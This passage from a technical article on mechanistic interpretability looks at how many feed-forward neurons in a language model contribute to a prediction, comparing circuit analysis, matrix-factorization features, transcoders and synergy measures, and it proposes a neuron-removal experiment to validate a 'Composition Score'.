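| Differentiators | 10 | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | 4% | −0.3% |

The core writes more than twice as much as the differentiators, but removing it does much less harm. Balogh attributes this to the residual stream already favouring the common words that the core promotes. The two columns aren't fully comparable, though, because the perplexity figures cover all tokens. Removing the core raised perplexity by 2.4% on the less predictable tokens and lowered it by 0.4% on the more predictable ones, so most of its effect doesn't show in the average.

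Removing the exception neuron alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. Its activity is a reliable sign of which other neurons are active, but it doesn't control them. A neuron can therefore be very informative about a layer without being an important cause of the layer's output.

The remaining seven named neurons are "consensus neurons", and each responds to a different property of ordinary text. The layer raises the probability of the correct next token by an average of 19 percentage points when none of them is active, but lowers it by 2 points when all seven are.

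Balogh describes the layer's knowledge as spread over the other 3,040 or so neurons. The evidence is mostly negative. Balogh added up these neurons' writes on each of 160 factual prompts, and the answer reached the top ten on only 18, mainly those with few possible continuations, such as "300,000 km per". This shows that the facts are hard to find in the neurons' writes, but it doesn't show that the neurons store them together. Balogh concludes that the layer mostly strengthens or weakens what attention has already supplied.

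The pattern also changes with depth. *Darkness Visible* reports no similarly tight group in the earlier layers. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), a companion paper, describes single "gateway" neurons in layers 1 to 3, diffuse processing in layers 4 to 6, and consensus neurons in layers 7 to 11.

### Contributing to a prediction and deciding it

A layer in which one neuron produced the entire output scored 0.78 in an earlier example, so a high score doesn't prove that many neurons contributed. Even if many did, one of them may have determined the part of the prediction that a researcher cares about.

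Suppose a layer has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A thousand neurons each raise the logits of "is" and "are" by 0.01, and one neuron raises the logit of "are" by 2. All the coefficients are 1, and all other logits are zero.

| Active neurons | "are" | "is" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,001 | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Only the 1,000 | 29% | 29% | 42% |
| Only the one | 0.02% | 0.003% | 99.97% |

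The single neuron determines whether the verb is singular or plural, but only the thousand together make either verb likely. The effective number of contributors, measured by the size of the writes' logits, is 62. The Composition Score is 0.999 because every neuron's own prediction is nearly flat. Both figures are compatible with many neurons shaping the output, but neither shows that one neuron determines the choice between singular and plural.

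In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question about grammar. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for a circuit, a small set of neurons that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. The behaviour was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are", and they measured it by the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms.

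They replaced the coefficients of all neurons outside the circuit with averages and measured how much of the logit difference remained, which is the circuit's faithfulness. They also measured how much remained when they replaced only the coefficients of neurons in the circuit, which they call completeness. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. For example, if the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything averaged, 3.8 with only the circuit intact and 0.2 with only the circuit averaged, the scores are 0.95 and 0.05.

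A circuit of about 200 neurons got nearly perfect scores, out of almost 460,000 in the model, counting each neuron separately at each position in the text. But the neurons outside the circuit still contributed their averages. In the example with "is" and "are", the thousand neurons would still make both verbs likely, and a circuit of one neuron would get a perfect score.

Arora and colleagues also tested questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 cases by scaling a single neuron in layer 23. Again, the neuron controls a choice between answers that the rest of the model has made likely.

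It is less clear how often a small group of neurons can account for a layer's contribution. Shilov and colleagues found such groups, with at most 128 neurons, for at least one layer on 10.3% of new texts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. On the other texts, the model may have relied on many neurons, or the method may have missed a small group.

### How the choice of parts changes the answer

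In an earlier example, ten identical neurons with the value vector (0.3, 0.2, 0) together produced a layer's output of (3, 2, 0). The score was 0.78 and the effective number of contributors was 10. Suppose we instead treat the ten neurons as a single part that writes (3, 2, 0). Nothing in the model has changed, but that part's prediction is identical to the layer's, so the score falls to 0 and the effective number to 1.

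Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, give a practical way to regroup neurons. They record the neurons' coefficients in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as a product:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, a weighted combination of a small share of the layer's neurons. Y shows how strongly each feature is present at each token, and its entries can't be negative.

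Regrouping neurons into features can also turn one contributor into two. Shafran and colleagues found that features for different weekdays share core neurons and differ in a few others. Suppose the feature for Monday is neuron 1 plus neuron 2, and the one for Tuesday is neuron 1 minus neuron 2. If both features have a strength of 0.5, neuron 2 cancels out, so two features contribute but only neuron 1 is active.

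Strengthening these features steered a model's text towards a chosen concept better than strengthening sparse autoencoder features did. But the product only approximates the coefficients. The researcher also chooses the number of features in advance, so any count of contributors depends partly on that choice.

Some evidence also supports counting single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using only a few active features at a time. Many of these features read and write in nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In late layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, these neuron-like features made up 5.9% of the features but 57.9% of all feature activations. In the largest, the shares were 37.1% and 82.8%.

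Features that matched neurons were also more likely to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder again. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 94% of those that matched a neuron reappeared, compared with about 9% of the others. With a million features, the figures were about 91% and 1%.

Neurons are a poorer choice than transcoder features in early layers, where few features match them, and for very specific patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. The text that most activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons.

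The individual numbers in a layer's output vector are an even worse choice of parts. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many of them as neurons to build circuits. Two researchers could therefore describe the same behaviour differently, one as concentrated and the other as distributed, just because they counted different parts.

### Synergy

Partial information decomposition, a method from information theory, is a separate way to assess whether parts work together. It divides the information two sources carry about a target into three kinds. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together.

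In the two-neuron layer with value vectors (3, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 3), for example, token B comes first only if both neurons are active. Suppose a separate coin flip sets each neuron's coefficient to 1 or 0. Knowing one neuron's state gives 0.311 bits of information about whether B comes first. Knowing both gives 0.811 bits, which is 0.189 more than the sum of the two separate amounts, so at least 0.189 bits are synergistic.

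However, two duplicate neurons, either of which is enough to put a token first, would give the same figures. When independent coin flips set the neurons' states, needing both neurons and needing either one are symmetric cases, so the information measures can't distinguish them. Removing one neuron does distinguish them, because B loses first place while the duplicates' token keeps it.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) measured synergy between pairs of attention heads, and between pairs of experts in one mixture-of-experts model. Synergy was highest in the middle layers. Removing the most synergistic parts first changed the models' behaviour more than removing parts in random order. The parts removed first were mostly in the middle layers, so some of the difference may be due to their depth rather than their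 synergy.

The study doesn't cover neurons in a feed-forward layer. It also measures only the length of each part's output over time, so it can't show whether two parts promote the same word. A similar study of neurons would need to use the prediction as the target and include the direction of each neuron's output.

### An experiment to test the score

Gao and colleagues don't report removing any neurons. Shilov and colleagues do test removal on individual texts, but they select neurons by gradient, not by how closely the neurons' predictions match the layer's. A direct test of the Composition Score could have five steps:

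1. For each text and layer, calculate the score using every neuron, and record which neuron is nearest.
2. In separate runs, remove the nearest neuron, a random neuron from the same layer with a similar absolute coefficient, and the neuron with the largest write.
3. Use the neuron's average as the replacement, then repeat the test with its value on another text.
4. Measure the Jensen-Shannon distance between the predictions before and after each removal. Do this for the layer's own prediction, for the final prediction with later layers held fixed, and for the final prediction with later layers free to respond.
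5. Keep only the largest writes, replace the other coefficients with averages, and find how many neurons the model needs to stay close to its original prediction.

The results would support the score if, on low-scoring inputs, removing the nearest neuron had about the same effect as removing the largest writer and a much larger effect than removing the equally active random neuron. As the score rises, the gap between the effects of removing the nearest and random neurons should shrink, and the prediction should depend on more neurons. These patterns should also hold among inputs on which the layer is equally confident, because confidence alone can change the score.

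The results would count against the score if, on low-scoring inputs, the nearest neuron mattered no more than the random one even for the layer's own prediction, or if the number of neurons needed didn't rise with the score. If only the final prediction stayed the same, duplicates or compensation could be the reason, and the score might still describe the layer correctly. If the nearest neuron were nearly always the one with the largest write, comparing write sizes would identify it with much less computation.

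Showing that removing a neuron has a larger effect than removing a random one is weak evidence unless the two are equally active. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that models remained stable even after researchers masked 1,000 random neurons in the input weights. The effect of removing a single neuron can also be smaller than rounding error, as in the pruning study described at the beginning, so the test would need high numerical precision and many texts.

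The texts ending in "an" would make a good first test, because Shilov and colleagues have already identified neurons that matter there. In layer 14, the neuron that could produce most of the group's effect alone should be among the nearest to the layer's prediction, and the score should be lower than on other texts. If neither is true, the score fails to detect a neuron whose influence experiments have shown.
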